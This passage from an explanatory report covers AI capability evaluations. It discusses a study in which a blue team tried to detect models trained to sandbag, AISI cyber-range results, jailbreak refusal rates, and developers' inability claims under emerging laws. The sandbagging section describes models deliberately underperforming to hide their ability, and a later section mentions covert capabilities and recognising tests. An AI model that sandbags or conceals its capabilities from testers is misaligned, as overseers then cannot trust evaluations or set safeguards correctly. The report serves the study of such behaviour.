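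In the first phase the blue team spent up to 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers. In the second phase the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it got two out of five right. (In an easier practice game, reading transcripts and varying prompts had mostly worked, though the team still missed one sandbagger.)

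Training helped the most. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. The honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability ceiling, because the tester needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored badly before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

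Training the models not to refuse did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training them on tests where they already performed at full ability. The retraining of gpt-oss included both anti-refusal training and practice on related tasks. The sandbagging results suggest that only practice close to the actual test could be relied on to reveal hidden ability.

The remedy also requires a correct answer to train on, which testers may not have if the task is beyond human experts or too dangerous to write out. Taylor and colleagues used only tests with clear right answers and only ten models, including those in the practice game, so they give no detection rate that would carry over to other models. They caution that it may be easier to elicit hidden capabilities from models whose underperformance is controlled by a password than from models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. But a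 model that reasons openly about sandbagging might be easier to catch than the models in this study, which the red team had trained to sandbag directly.

### How a capability ceiling expires

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the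 network.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, its ten failures meant, with 95% confidence, that its success rate was at most 26%, which is far from showing that it lacked the ability. If three successes were split between two equally capable checkpoints, all three would go to the newer one about one time in ten, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck.

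A model's ceiling can also rise without any change to the model if it is allowed more tokens. AISI limits its tests of single skills to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The limit on the cyber ranges was 100 million tokens, and AISI expected performance there to keep improving with more.

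#### Zero Energy

In response, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

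AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts and quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the range to hold for much longer:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | 95% floor on success rate |
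|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |

The floors are one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, and they apply only under the conditions of the test. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists these:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them.
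- One group of Windows security features was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations do.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

These conditions make it harder to conclude that the Astra models could break into a real company. They also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because failing an easier test is stronger evidence of inability. Zorz also reports that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, so even the successes do not establish an upper limit on what these models can do.

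The Astra results don't contradict anything AISI had found about GPT-5.6 Sol. But the more general belief that AI models could not break into a network of this kind lasted only until AISI tested the next generation.

#### How long a margin lasts

AISI's data on task length make it possible to convert a safety margin into time. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every $d$ months, and the hazardous task is $m$ times as long as the longest that current models can manage, the margin lasts about

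$$d \times \log_2 m \ \text{months}$$

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long, which leaves a margin of 4.9 doublings. At the doubling time of 8 months that AISI estimated in November 2025, that margin would have lasted more than three years. At its revised estimate of 4.7 months, from February 2026, the margin would have lasted just under two years. But less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time on these tasks, and six tasks are a very small sample. Still, a developer who had relied on either trend would have greatly overestimated how long the margin would last.

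A developer can respond to a dangerous capability by restricting access to the model, but other developers' open models may soon catch up. The Decoder reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models in AISI's tests on The Last Ones. AISI had not tuned the tests for the open models, so the true gap may be smaller.

### What developers claim to have ruled out

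By 2026 developers could no longer make some of these claims. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High". OpenAI did not have to prove that Astra had reached that level. Under a rule like this, a developer that cannot establish an upper bound on a capability acts as if the model has it, which is sensible because the evidence mostly yields lower bounds. AISI's later results supported the rating.

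The safety argument for Astra then had to rest on safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, and new attacks could succeed more often than that.

Anthropic still makes several inability claims. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Based on tests before release, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the next threshold, at which it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of either kind. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model,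 so the release did not depend on the inability claim alone.

The card also claims that the model remains well below the level of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers, and therefore assesses the risk from automated AI research as low. As evidence, it reports that the model speeds up Anthropic's research in line with current trends, and that outside testing by METR, a research organisation, produced consistent findings. A trend is fairly weak evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, given how quickly the Mythos Preview results broke AISI's trend.

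Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do much harm without being noticed. Because this claim concerns hidden ability, sandbagging directly threatens it. The report lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

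Anthropic expresses its confidence in these claims in words such as "low" and "unlikely". Readers cannot calculate from such words how often similar claims should turn out wrong, although a developer could keep and publish a record of how often they do. The *Risk Report* also announces revised thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in successive reports. The developer has to make the case again for each new model, and Anthropic released the successors to its 5.1 models ten weeks after them, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

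### What the law requires

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and sets no maximum probability.

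The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a bound. Signatories have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may express the estimates in numbers or words. They also have to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that underestimate a model and for capabilities that improve after the assessment, but developers choose its size.
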